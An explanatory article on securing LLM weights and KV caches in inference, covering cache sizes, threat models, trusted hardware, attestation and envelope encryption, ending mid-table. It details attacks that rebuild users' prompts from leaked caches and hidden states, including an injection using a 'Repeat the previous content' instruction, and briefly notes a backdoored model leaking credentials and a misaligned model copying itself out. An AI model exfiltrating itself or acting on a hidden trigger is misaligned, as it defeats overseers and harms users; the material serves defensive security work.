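# Protecting model weights and key-value caches during LLM inference and migration

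## What is secret in a running language model, and where it is kept

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies that offer LLMs to the public run them on servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), often rented from a cloud provider. Two kinds of data on these servers need to stay secret. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. They belong to the developer, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The key-value cache, or KV cache, holds intermediate results from one user's conversation, and an attacker who captures it can often reconstruct the text. The operator has to protect both on disks, on networks and in the GPU during computation, where protecting them is hardest.

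Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and needs little else to use it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also has to know the model's architecture, but many engineers already do, one of them could leave with it memorised, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A leaked conversation instead harms the user, who may have pasted a contract, a medical history or an employer's source code into the prompt.

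### From tokens to keys and values

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for building them. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, is a convenient example. Meta has published its weights, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, roughly four for every three words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which for this model has 128,256 entries according to the configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). A lookup table, which is part of the weights, turns that number into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each of which changes it. At any point in this process, the vector is the token's hidden state, the model's working representation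 of that token in its context.

Inside a layer, the model multiplies the hidden state x by three matrices of weights and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. Each comparison is a dot product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns these numbers into fractions that add up to one, and the model uses the fractions to mix the value vectors:

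output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

K and V are the stacked keys and values of every token so far, and d is the length of one key. This step, called attention, is how one token takes in information from others. The model then processes the result with another block of weights and starts the next layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry, and the software picks the next token from those scores.

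Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)* describes an 8B model with 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. Meta adopted this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, partly to shrink the cache.

A token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values don't change once the model has computed them. Every later token needs them, so the server stores them in the cache. Without it, producing the thousandth token would mean running the previous 999 through all 32 layers again. The server discards the queries because only the current step uses them, as Raschka points out in an explainer on long contexts.

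From the second layer upward, a token's hidden state includes information from all the tokens before it, so the same word gets different keys in different sentences. A server can therefore normally reuse cached keys and values only where a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. This is called prefix caching, and it is useful because many requests begin with the same system prompt, document or earlier turns of a chat.

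### Prefill and decode

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt in parallel and writes each token's keys and values to the cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each step adds one token's keys and values to the cache and reads those of all earlier tokens. Prefill accounts for much of the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. Prefix caching shortens that delay by skipping the part of prefill that the server has already done.

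Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, describe prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory bandwidth. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, reports that when a GPU serves a single request, decode performs about one arithmetic operation for each byte it reads. An Nvidia H100 could perform about 295 in the same time, so decode spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

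An H100 reading at its full 3.35 terabytes a second needs almost 5 milliseconds to read the 16-bit weights of Llama-3.1-8B once, and it must read them at every decode step. Reading a long conversation's key-value cache adds another millisecond or more. Both secrets therefore pass through the GPU's arithmetic units in readable form at every step, and a protective measure that adds work to those reads slows the whole answer.

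### How large the secrets are

Singh gives the size of the cache for ordinary transformers as a product of five factors for each token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Head dimension is the length of each of these vectors, which is 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. If each number is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 English words, takes exactly 4 GiB. The weights take about 16 GB, since there are eight billion numbers at 2 bytes each. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 16 GiB (about 17 GB), slightly more than the weights.

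Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits, but the key-value cache stores more than a million bits for each token. This redundancy gives good reason to suspect that an attacker can reconstruct the text from the cache.

One loaded copy of the weights serves every request on the machine, but each active conversation has its own cache. The caches of eight users with 32,768 tokens each total 32 GiB, twice the size of the model that serves them. The developer's secret, the weights, stays the same for as long as the model is in service, while the users' caches change with every token.

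Cache size per token varies with the model's design, sometimes by a lot. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector from which the model can recover keys and values. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), this takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, where conventional attention with a full set of key-value heads would take 65,536. The saving also depends on the serving software. *KV-LTM* (2026), a proposal to keep users' caches as the long-term memory of a personal assistant, calculates that the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite takes 31,104 bytes per token if the software stores the compressed form and 276,480 if it stores the expanded one. An auditor therefore has to find out both which model a deployment runs and which form its software stores.

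In the hybrid model Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing key-value cache, which *Minima-KV* (2026) puts at 65,536 bytes per token. The other 48 layers compress the conversation into a fixed-size recurrent state, which the cache-size formula leaves out. This state also comes from the user's text, and encrypting only the growing cache would leave the state readable, whether or not an attacker could use it.

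### The places where state is kept

Security engineers classify data as at rest (in storage), in transit (moving between devices), or in use (where a processor is working on it). Weights and KV caches go through all three states, in roughly opposite directions. Weights start in storage and move to the GPU, while a KV cache is created on the GPU and moves off it when GPU memory runs short or another machine takes over.

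| Place | Weights | KV cache | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server disk | Local copy for loading | Blocks that the server has offloaded; saved sessions | At rest |
| Remote store | Master copy and backups | Prefixes that several servers reuse | At rest |
| Network | Transfer from store to server | Transfer between machines or to a store | In transit |
| Host memory (the CPU's own) | Staging area during loading | Offloaded blocks awaiting reuse | In use |
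| CPU-GPU link | Crossed at every load | Crossed at every offload and reload | In transit |
| GPU memory | Present as long as the model serves | Present as long as the request runs | In use |
| Links between GPUs | Crossed when one GPU passes weights to another | Crossed when one GPU passes a cache to another | In transit |

Engineers count host memory as "in use" because the processor works on it directly, but this label is partly a convention, since a cache block may stay there for minutes while nothing computes on it. Moving blocks from GPU memory to host memory, a disk or a remote store is called offloading. Serving software generally handles the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and keeps a table of where each block is. For Llama-3.1-8B, one such block is 2 MiB, and it is the natural unit for software to encrypt, move or share.

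Most servers use GPUs with their own memory, and all data entering or leaving it crosses a link, usually PCIe, the standard connector for expansion cards. Weights can cross this link often. Noor and colleagues describe services that shut a model down when demand falls and load it again when a request arrives. Each load takes tens of seconds to minutes because gigabytes must pass over the network and the link. Some operators also run prefill and decode on different machines. The prompt's entire cache, 4 GiB in the case above, then travels between them before the second word of the answer appears.

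Large models also create traffic between GPUs. The weights of Llama-3-70B take 140 GB at 16 bits and do not fit into the 80 GB of one H100, so an operator has to spread them over several GPUs. Hidden states or partial results then cross the links for every token, depending on how the operator divides the model. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B is only 8 KiB, but it too comes from the prompt.

This inventory matters because an attacker can target whichever copy is least protected. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its 38 ways of stealing weights, which would include a forgotten backup or a cache directory on a shared disk.

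### Who might be looking

An attacker who is a customer of the application programming interface (API), the service's public entrance for programs, has the least access. This attacker can send prompts, read the answers and any probabilities reported with them, and measure response times. The usual target is the model. RAND considers it theft to recover the weights or a working equivalent from outputs (model extraction) or to train a new model on those outputs (distillation).

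Another customer of the same service may use the same access to seek other people's prompts. Two customers may share a GPU, a memory pool or a set of cached prefixes, and anything they share can leak information about one to the other through a side channel. A side channel is an unintended signal that depends on secret data, such as a response time. Noor and colleagues name prompt leakage between customers as a risk of sharing KV caches.

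A network observer sits on the path between user and service, or between two machines in a data centre. Encryption hides the content of messages from this attacker, but not their size or timing.

The host operator is whoever administers the machine and controls its operating system and its hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes the operator's powers in the threat model behind Intel's SGX, an early hardware protection. The attacker can run any privileged instruction, start, pause and destroy protected programs at will, and control memory mapping, devices and scheduling. A cloud provider has these powers, and so does an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials. A model developer's customer can also be the host operator. When a bank runs a developer's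 model in its own data centre, the bank owns the conversations, but to the developer it is a host operator who might copy the weights.

Someone with physical access to the hardware can also attach probes to a memory bus, record power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb the supply voltage to cause a chip error that reveals secret data. A technician, a thief in the supply chain or a state agency with a warrant could have this access, though their budgets differ greatly.

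RAND grades whole organisations by the attackers they can withstand. Security level 1 (SL1) likely stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professionals, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 adds encryption of weights in transit, and SL4 adds confidential computing, which protects data in use. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is meant to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. The draft also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that threat.

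RAND wrote these levels for weights, so a high level gives less assurance that conversations are protected. For example, one SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where weights are stored. At one megabit a second, a terabyte of weights takes three months to get out, while the text of a 25,000-word prompt takes a second or two.

### Encryption, trusted hardware and attestation

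Encryption turns data into ciphertext that is unreadable without the key. Plain encryption does not stop an attacker from altering the ciphertext, so engineers prefer authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM. It takes a key, the data and a nonce, which is a number that must never repeat under the same key, and produces the ciphertext and a short tag. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if even one bit has changed. The tag can also cover a label that stays readable, such as the session a cache block belongs to, so that nobody can pass off one user's block as another's. Authenticated encryption does not hide how long a message is or when it was sent. An old message with a valid tag also passes the check unless the software adds a counter or version number and verifies it.

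Disk encryption protects against the theft of a drive. While the server runs, the operating system holds the key and decrypts whatever an authorised program reads, so the host operator can see everything. Link encryption, such as the TLS protocol that secures web traffic, protects data only while it travels between two endpoints. It also depends on its implementation, and RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a leading TLS library. Neither method protects data during computation, when the processor needs it unencrypted.

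A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data during that interval. RAND's undated guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a TEE as an isolated area of a computer whose hardware encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts them only when a computation requires it, even if the operating system is compromised. The most important type for LLMs is the confidential VM, a whole virtual machine that runs inside a processor's TEE, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Confidential GPU mode extends the protection to the GPU. It blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts the link to the CPU.

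The owner of the data has to trust the manufacturer instead of the cloud provider, and Wang and Oswald note that the security of a TEE, unlike that of purely cryptographic methods, is difficult to prove rigorously. Claims about physical attacks deserve particular suspicion. RAND's guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a custodian of digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. But Thiergart and colleagues report that the commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks altogether, and these exclusions are a safer guide than Vaultody's claim.

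Attestation lets people check that a TEE is running before they trust it with secrets. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in it, then signs the fingerprint and details of the hardware's version and settings with a key that only a genuine chip can hold. A developer who wants to run a model on a rented machine keeps the weights encrypted and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only if the signed statement matches an approved configuration. A user's software can make the same check before it sends a prompt. Wang and Oswald describe remote attestation as verifying the initial state of a TEE. If an attacker later takes over the approved software through a flaw in it, the signed statement still looks valid, and the decryption key is already in memory.

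## What a captured KV cache or hidden state reveals

Researchers have reconstructed prompts from captured KV caches, often word for word, even though the cached values in most layers mix each token with the tokens before it. An attacker's success depends mainly on whether they also have the model's weights. Operators can weigh this risk against the extra work of encrypting the cache every time a server stores or moves it.

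*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents three attacks of this kind. The attacker runs the inference service, knows the weights, and reads caches that the server has moved out of protected memory, but cannot see into the GPU while it computes. Anyone who obtains a cache from an open model is in the same position, because the weights are free to download, whereas an outside thief would also have to steal the weights of a closed model.

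The attacks were tested on 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and seven models with one to eight billion weights. The main measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Identical texts score 1, and random text scored below 0.1 in these tests.

### Solving for the input

The most direct attack, inversion, undoes the multiplication that produced the keys and values. Models such as Llama also rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, which is how attention takes word order into account. With this rotation R_i included, the key and value of the token at position i are

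k_i = x_i W_K R_i,  v_i = x_i W_V

where x_i is the input to that layer's attention step. The rotation depends only on the position, so the attacker knows it. If W_K and W_V are square matrices that have an inverse, the attacker can solve for the input:

x_i = k_i R_i⁻¹ W_K⁻¹,  x_i = v_i W_V⁻¹

In the first layer, x_i is a rescaled copy of the token's vector from the lookup table, so comparing x_i with the table identifies the token. In deeper layers, x_i comes from a hidden state that depends on the whole context, so this comparison no longer works. Luo and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, an older model with a full set of key-value heads. They recovered the prompts perfectly from the first layer (BERTScore 1.000) but got noise from the middle and last layers.

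Grouped-query attention usually defeats inversion, but an operator can't count on it as a safeguard. In Llama-3.1-8B, the input has 4,096 numbers, but the eight key-value heads together produce a key of only 1,024. The attacker has 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns, or 2,048 equations with the values added, so infinitely many inputs fit. The attack failed on this model, with a score of 0.071. But it scored 1.000 on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which also uses grouped-query attention. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high rank of that model's projections relative to the size of its hidden state, which let a least-squares estimate get close enough to the right token.

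### Matching against a locally computed cache

The equations have too many solutions only if x_i could be any vector at all. In practice the next token is one of 128,256, and an attacker with the weights can try them. This is the matching attack, which Luo and colleagues call a collision attack. The attacker rebuilds the prompt from left to right. At position i, with the earlier tokens x_<i already known, the attacker runs a local copy of the model on candidate tokens and picks the one whose key lies closest to the captured key:

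t_i* = argmin over t in V of D(K_leaked,i , K_local,i(t | x_<i))

V is the vocabulary and D is a distance, here Euclidean. The attacker only runs the model forwards, so the projection need not be invertible and the attack works on any layer. Grouped-query attention makes the keys shorter, but different tokens still produce different keys.

Trying every token at every position would be slow, so Luo and colleagues tested candidates in batches of 256, starting with the tokens with the highest model probability. They stopped as soon as one candidate's distance fell more than three standard deviations below its batch's average. On Llama-3.2-1B, searching only the most probable eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1% of the full search's accuracy and cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds.

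The stopping rule also causes mistakes. About 0.13% of wrong tokens pass it by chance, and one wrong token spoils what follows, because the attacker then computes all later keys from the wrong prefix. If the right token is 64th in line, the attacker has to reject 63 others first and succeeds 91.84% of the time. If every token were that far down the list, the attacker would recover a 50-token prompt without errors less than 2% of the time.

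An attacker can do better by profiling the model: feeding it known prompts, recording the distances for right and wrong tokens, and choosing the threshold τ accordingly. For a right token in place r,

P(success | r) = P(d_other > τ)^(r−1) × P(d_target < τ)

A strict threshold τ accepts fewer wrong tokens but may reject the right one. With a well-chosen τ, Luo and colleagues recovered almost all the text from any single layer of each of the five models whose exact weights the attacker had. The lowest BERTScore was 0.983, for the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows how the scores fall as the attacker knows less.

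| Attacker's knowledge | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights of Llama-3.1-8B, no profiling | 0.873 | 0.652 | 0.764 |
| Exact weights of Llama-3.1-8B, profiled | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Only the base of a fine-tuned model, no profiling | 0.642 | 0.492 | 0.635 |
| Only the base of a fine-tuned model, profiled | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| Weights of a separately trained model, profiled | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

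The fine-tuned model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained further, and the attacker had only Meta's original. Luo and colleagues call the attack highly effective in this case. That is true for the first layer but hardly for the middle one, where profiling made the result worse. They infer that the correct token there usually ranks below 128th on the list. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.885, 0.251 and 0.829 for this case, so the last-layer figure in particular is uncertain.) The weak result on the middle layer does little to protect users, because an attacker who captures the whole cache can use the first layer instead.

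The bottom row comes from using LLaMA-7B's weights against LLaMA-2-7B, the only such pair tested. One pair is limited evidence, but the failure is expected because separate training runs produce unrelated weights. Keeping weights secret therefore also helps protect users. If the weights leak, someone who recorded unencrypted caches a year earlier can start reading them.

### Asking the model to repeat a stolen conversation

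In an injection attack, the attacker loads a stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The attacker needs the instruction because attention requires queries as well as the cached keys and values. The model computes queries from the instruction and answers as though the stolen conversation were earlier in its context.

Injection takes a single run of the model and no search, but it needs the cache of every layer and the result is less exact. Across the six models for which the attacker had the exact or base weights, the average BERTScore was 0.58 and the average ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, was 0.42. An attacker could learn what a conversation was about, but could not reliably copy a password from it. Having only the base of the fine-tuned model made little difference, with a score of 0.610 against 0.616 for Llama-3.1-8B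 with its exact weights. Luo and colleagues also argue that injection would still work if software discarded less important cache entries to save memory, which breaks the exact correspondence that matching relies on.

Deleting the sensitive part of a cache may not remove the sensitive information. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for reusing cached passages in new prompts, describes a small experiment in which a family name appeared in the text before a passage, and only the passage's cache was kept. When the model later answered a question with that cache, it could still produce the name, presumably because keys and values also depend on earlier text. The testbed therefore leaves user-specific text out of the prompt when it creates a reusable cache, which is safer than removing it afterwards.

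### Why the text survives so many layers

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard transformer gives any two different prompts different hidden states at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Many researchers had assumed instead that deep layers discard information about the exact input, because several of a transformer's operations can map different inputs to the same output.

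The proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r(s; θ) is the last token's hidden state for prompt s, and h measures the difference between two prompts' hidden states. A transformer's operations are smooth enough to make h a real-analytic function of the weights, so h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have no chance of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because some hand-picked weights give the two prompts different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore separate the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent steps can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot collapse it onto the set where the hidden states coincide.

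The theorem assumes smooth operations and exact arithmetic, but computers round. A developer could also force a collision by giving two tokens the same vector. To see whether rounding matters, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same final state. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. Storing the weights in 4 or 8 bits also produced no collisions. Rounding the hidden states themselves can produce some, but far too few to hide ordinary prompts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

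Injectivity means that only one prompt fits the captured state, but it does not provide a way to find that prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, identifies the difficulty as finding it efficiently. An attacker who has the hidden states of every position at one layer can use SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. Like the matching attack, SIPIT recovers one token at a time, and it uses gradients to choose promising candidates. It needs at most one trial per vocabulary entry at each position and tolerates errors in the captured state of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates.

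SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without a mistake, in an average of 28 seconds, compared with over an hour for trying candidates at random. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens perfectly in about nine minutes each. These are short prompts and small models. Nikolaou and colleagues left recovery from the last token's state alone to future work, so a single intercepted hidden state is less useful to an attacker than the states for every token.

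The theorem in the SIPIT paper covers hidden states. A KV cache holds projections of those states, which are smaller than the originals under grouped-query attention. The paper mentions a leaked cache as a natural setting for SIPIT, but its tests used hidden states. The experiments by Luo and colleagues are better evidence about caches.

### Hidden states, long prompts and larger models

Hidden states leave a machine whenever an operator splits a model's layers between computers, such as a user's device and a cloud server. A provider may also show them to an outside auditor who checks the model for errors or misuse. Dong, Meng and colleagues attacked both arrangements in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), using much longer prompts than those in the SIPIT tests.

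An attacker who has the weights can search for all the input tokens at once instead of trying them one by one. The attack starts from arbitrary input vectors, runs them through the first layers, and repeatedly adjusts them all to bring the result closer to the captured state. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token in the lookup table. This works well in shallow layers. In deep layers the adjustments become very unstable, so Dong and colleagues kept them within bounds by building each input vector from a fixed set of about 4,000 directions.

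Dong and colleagues' best-known example is a 4,112-token medical prompt, which they rebuilt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 score of 86.88. F1 combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that were correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. They recovered none of this model's long prompts without errors, but many errors were close substitutes, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". On the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, they recovered 64% of the long prompts in one set exactly. They suspect that a small difference in how Qwen's attention computes its vectors explains the better result, but they did not test this.

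Larger models gave no extra protection. On a set of long mental-health prompts, the attack reached an F1 of 88.34 on Llama-3.3-70B, against 78.53 on the 8B model with the same settings, but it took seven times as long and used ten times the memory. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise found that prompts lay further apart in Llama-3.1-70B than in the 8B model. Neither study tested a model with more than 70 billion weights, and companies now serve much larger ones, but these results give no reason to expect size alone to hide a prompt.

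This attack suffers more than matching does when the attacker knows only the base of a fine-tuned model. Against a medical version of Llama-3, Dong and colleagues reached an F1 of at best 43.35 on mental-health prompts, even after adjusting the base model to imitate the target. A different approach worked better and needs no weights. An attacker who can submit texts and see the resulting hidden states trains a second model to translate states back into text. On Llama-3.3-70B, this translator reached an F1 of 90.75 on mental-health prompts. It reached only 60.44 on coding prompts, because its training texts resembled them less, and it tended to leave out whole sentences. Dong and colleagues say their methods can extend to KV caches. If so, a provider can't rely on keeping its weights secret when attackers can submit their own prompts and see the resulting states.

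Images are harder to recover than text because an attacker has no finite list of candidates to check. In *Inverting the Hidden*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both images and text from the hidden states of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their attacker knows the weights of the layers that run on the user's device. They recovered up to 99% of text tokens and rebuilt images with roughly half the error of the best earlier method.

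### Making the numbers less informative

Adding random noise to intermediate state is the simplest way to obscure the prompt, but it works poorly. Luo and colleagues added noise to caches under differential privacy, a mathematical framework in which smaller values of a parameter ε give stronger guarantees. Strong guarantees use values of about 1 to 10. At ε = 100 million, where the guarantee is practically meaningless, Llama-3.2-1B's score on the reading test SQuAD fell from 0.457 to 0.258, while profiled matching still recovered the text with a BERTScore of at least 0.973. At ε = 10 million, the model got no reading questions right, yet matching without profiling still reached a BERTScore of 0.672 on the last layer.

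Dong and colleagues found the same imbalance with hidden states. Storing the model in 4 or 8 bits barely affected their translator. Randomly setting 70% or more of the numbers to zero reduced the model to guessing on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but the reconstructed prompts were still more than 70% similar to the originals. Adding noise to the input vectors stopped the attack only at levels that also reduced the model to guessing. The attacker needs only enough signal to tell one token from another, which is less than the model needs to do useful work.

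Trained modules can remove information more selectively. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) consider a user's device that runs the first four layers and sends the result to a cloud server. After each of these layers, they insert a small trained "privacy adapter" that compresses the hidden state into a shorter vector and expands it again. During training, a simulated attacker learns to identify tokens from the output, while the adapters learn to make this harder without badly degrading the model's next-token predictions.

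The adapters reduced recovery of sensitive tokens, such as medical terms and names, by 15 to 35% on three models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and added less than 9% to response time. Two settings, the weight given to privacy and the length of the short vector, control how much prediction quality the user loses. Some loss is unavoidable because, as Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove, the transmitted state cannot contain more information about the next token than about the prompt. Removing all information about the prompt would therefore leave nothing to predict from.

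They also explain why gentler changes fail. A common design adds a small learned correction δ(h) to the hidden state h. If the correction always changes more slowly than h, an attacker can recover h from h + δ(h), so no information is lost. In their tests, such corrections cut the simulated attacker's accuracy to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of tokens. A defence of this kind should therefore be tested against a new attacker trained against the finished system.

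For the adapters themselves, they give a limit on how often any attack can recover a whole prompt:

P(exact recovery) ≤ (I(x; A) + 1) / log |Xⁿ|

I(x; A) is the number of bits that the transmitted state A reveals about the prompt x, and |Xⁿ| is the number of possible prompts of n tokens. The limit is useful only if I(x; A) is small, and the adapter's shape does not ensure this. The shortest vector tested has 256 numbers. Even at one bit per number, it could carry 256 bits, far more than the 15 needed to identify a token in Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000. The protection therefore depends on how well the training went, and a better attacker might recover more. The design also assumes that the user's device runs the first layers. A provider that runs the whole model still has the prompt and the unprotected caches of those layers.

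For these reasons, blurring can at best supplement encryption. Dong and colleagues recommend running the whole model inside confidential VMs and GPUs. Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which uses secret matrices to scramble the cache in a way the server can reverse without losing accuracy.

### What cached keys reveal about the weights

A cache might also put the developer at risk, because someone who can read the cache of their own prompts knows both the tokens and the resulting keys, and could try to work out the weights from them. The argument below is derived from the projection equation, not from an experiment.

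In the first layer of a Llama-type model, the input to attention depends only on the token. After undoing the rotation, the attacker knows the product of that input and W_K. With enough prompts, the attacker can collect this product for every token in the vocabulary:

A = N W_K

N is the table of rescaled token vectors, with 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns for Llama-3.1-8B, and W_K has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. The attacker has A but neither of its factors, and A does not determine them. For any invertible matrix M,

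N W_K = (N M)(M⁻¹ W_K)

so infinitely many pairs of matrices produce exactly the same keys. Adding the values does not settle the matter, because the same M works for W_V. First-layer caches therefore give away products of token vectors and projections, but not the separate matrices.

An attacker may already know N, however, for example if a company fine-tunes an open model and leaves its token vectors and their rescaling unchanged. In that case, 4,096 tokens with independent vectors are enough to solve for W_K and W_V, which together hold 8.4 million weights, about 0.1% of the model. Later layers are much better protected because their inputs are hidden states that depend on many other weights and do not appear in the cache.

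The product A is more dangerous to other users than to the developer. In the first layer, a token has the same value vector in every prompt and at every position, apart from rounding. An attacker who has seen the caches of their own prompts can record these vectors and look them up in another user's cache, without having the model's weights. Even an attacker with no known prompts could see which tokens repeat, as in a simple substitution cipher. Keeping the weights secret stops the matching attack but not this one, so an operator of a closed model still has to encrypt the cache.

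## Encrypting stored weights and deciding who gets the key

A developer can leave encrypted weight files on ordinary storage, because a thief can't use them without the key. It is harder to ensure that a machine administered by someone else gets the key only while it runs the right software. The developer signs the weight files, encrypts them in pieces, encrypts the keys to those pieces under a master key, and distributes the result. To run the model, a server proves what hardware and software it has, receives the key, and decrypts the weights in protected memory. Over time, the developer replaces keys and withdraws permissions.

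*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a reference design for most of this procedure. The design assumes that the attacker controls every machine and network outside the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The model's owner, the user and the cloud provider also treat each other as possible attackers. The paper covers only inference, and it warns that insecure backups elsewhere may defeat the protection.

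### What disk encryption stops

Disk encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive, but on a running server the operating system decrypts files for any authorised program. An intruder who has logged in as an administrator can therefore read the weights. A backup program also receives the decrypted weights and may store them somewhere less secure.

A confidential VM can shut out the host operator by encrypting its own virtual disk with a key that it receives only after attestation.

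### Signing and encrypting the files

A digital signature lets anyone with the developer's public key check that a file is the one the developer released. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, which it built with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The library computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the library then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The developer can sign with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, a service that records signatures in a public log. The documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1* advises signers to watch this log for their own identity, since an unexpected entry may mean someone else is signing in their name.

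Tampering with a weight file can also expose secrets. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when loaded, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. If a server loads a doctored Pickle file inside a TEE, the attacker's code can read the key and the users' prompts. Checking the file's signature before loading it prevents this attack.

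The same article describes a subtler kind of tampering, in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a coding tool, the altered model disclosed project credentials when triggered. Guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommends checking a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and recording a missing signature as an open risk. A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already present when the developer signed the model.

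After signing, the developer splits the weights into shards and encrypts each one under its own random data key D_i. A master key K then encrypts, or wraps, the data keys:

c_i = AES-GCM(D_i, nonce_i, shard_i, label_i)

w_i = Wrap(K, D_i)

In envelope encryption, the encrypted shards c_i and the wrapped keys w_i can travel together, and only the wrapping key K needs special protection. The authenticated label should include the model, the version and the shard's position, so that nobody can reorder the shards or substitute one from an older version.

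AES-GCM can encrypt just under 64 GiB in one message, so a large model such as Llama-3-70B, whose weights take 140 GB, must be split into shards. Smaller shards also let a server check and load one piece while it fetches the next. With 1 GiB shards, each with its own 32-byte data key, this model has 131 keys totaling about 4 kilobytes. To change the master key, the developer re-encrypts only those keys.

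Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against encrypting too much data under one key. Weights are so large that a developer could exceed a cipher's safe limits by using a single key to encrypt many models, or the same model many times. Decryption takes little time. Several modern processor cores can together decrypt 10 GB a second, so 140 GB takes 14 seconds per load, although confidential GPU mode adds to the loading time.

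### Who holds the master key

The master key should be kept in a service that uses it on request but never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this service a key management system, which also serves as the key broker in their design, and they compare three places for it.

| Location | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
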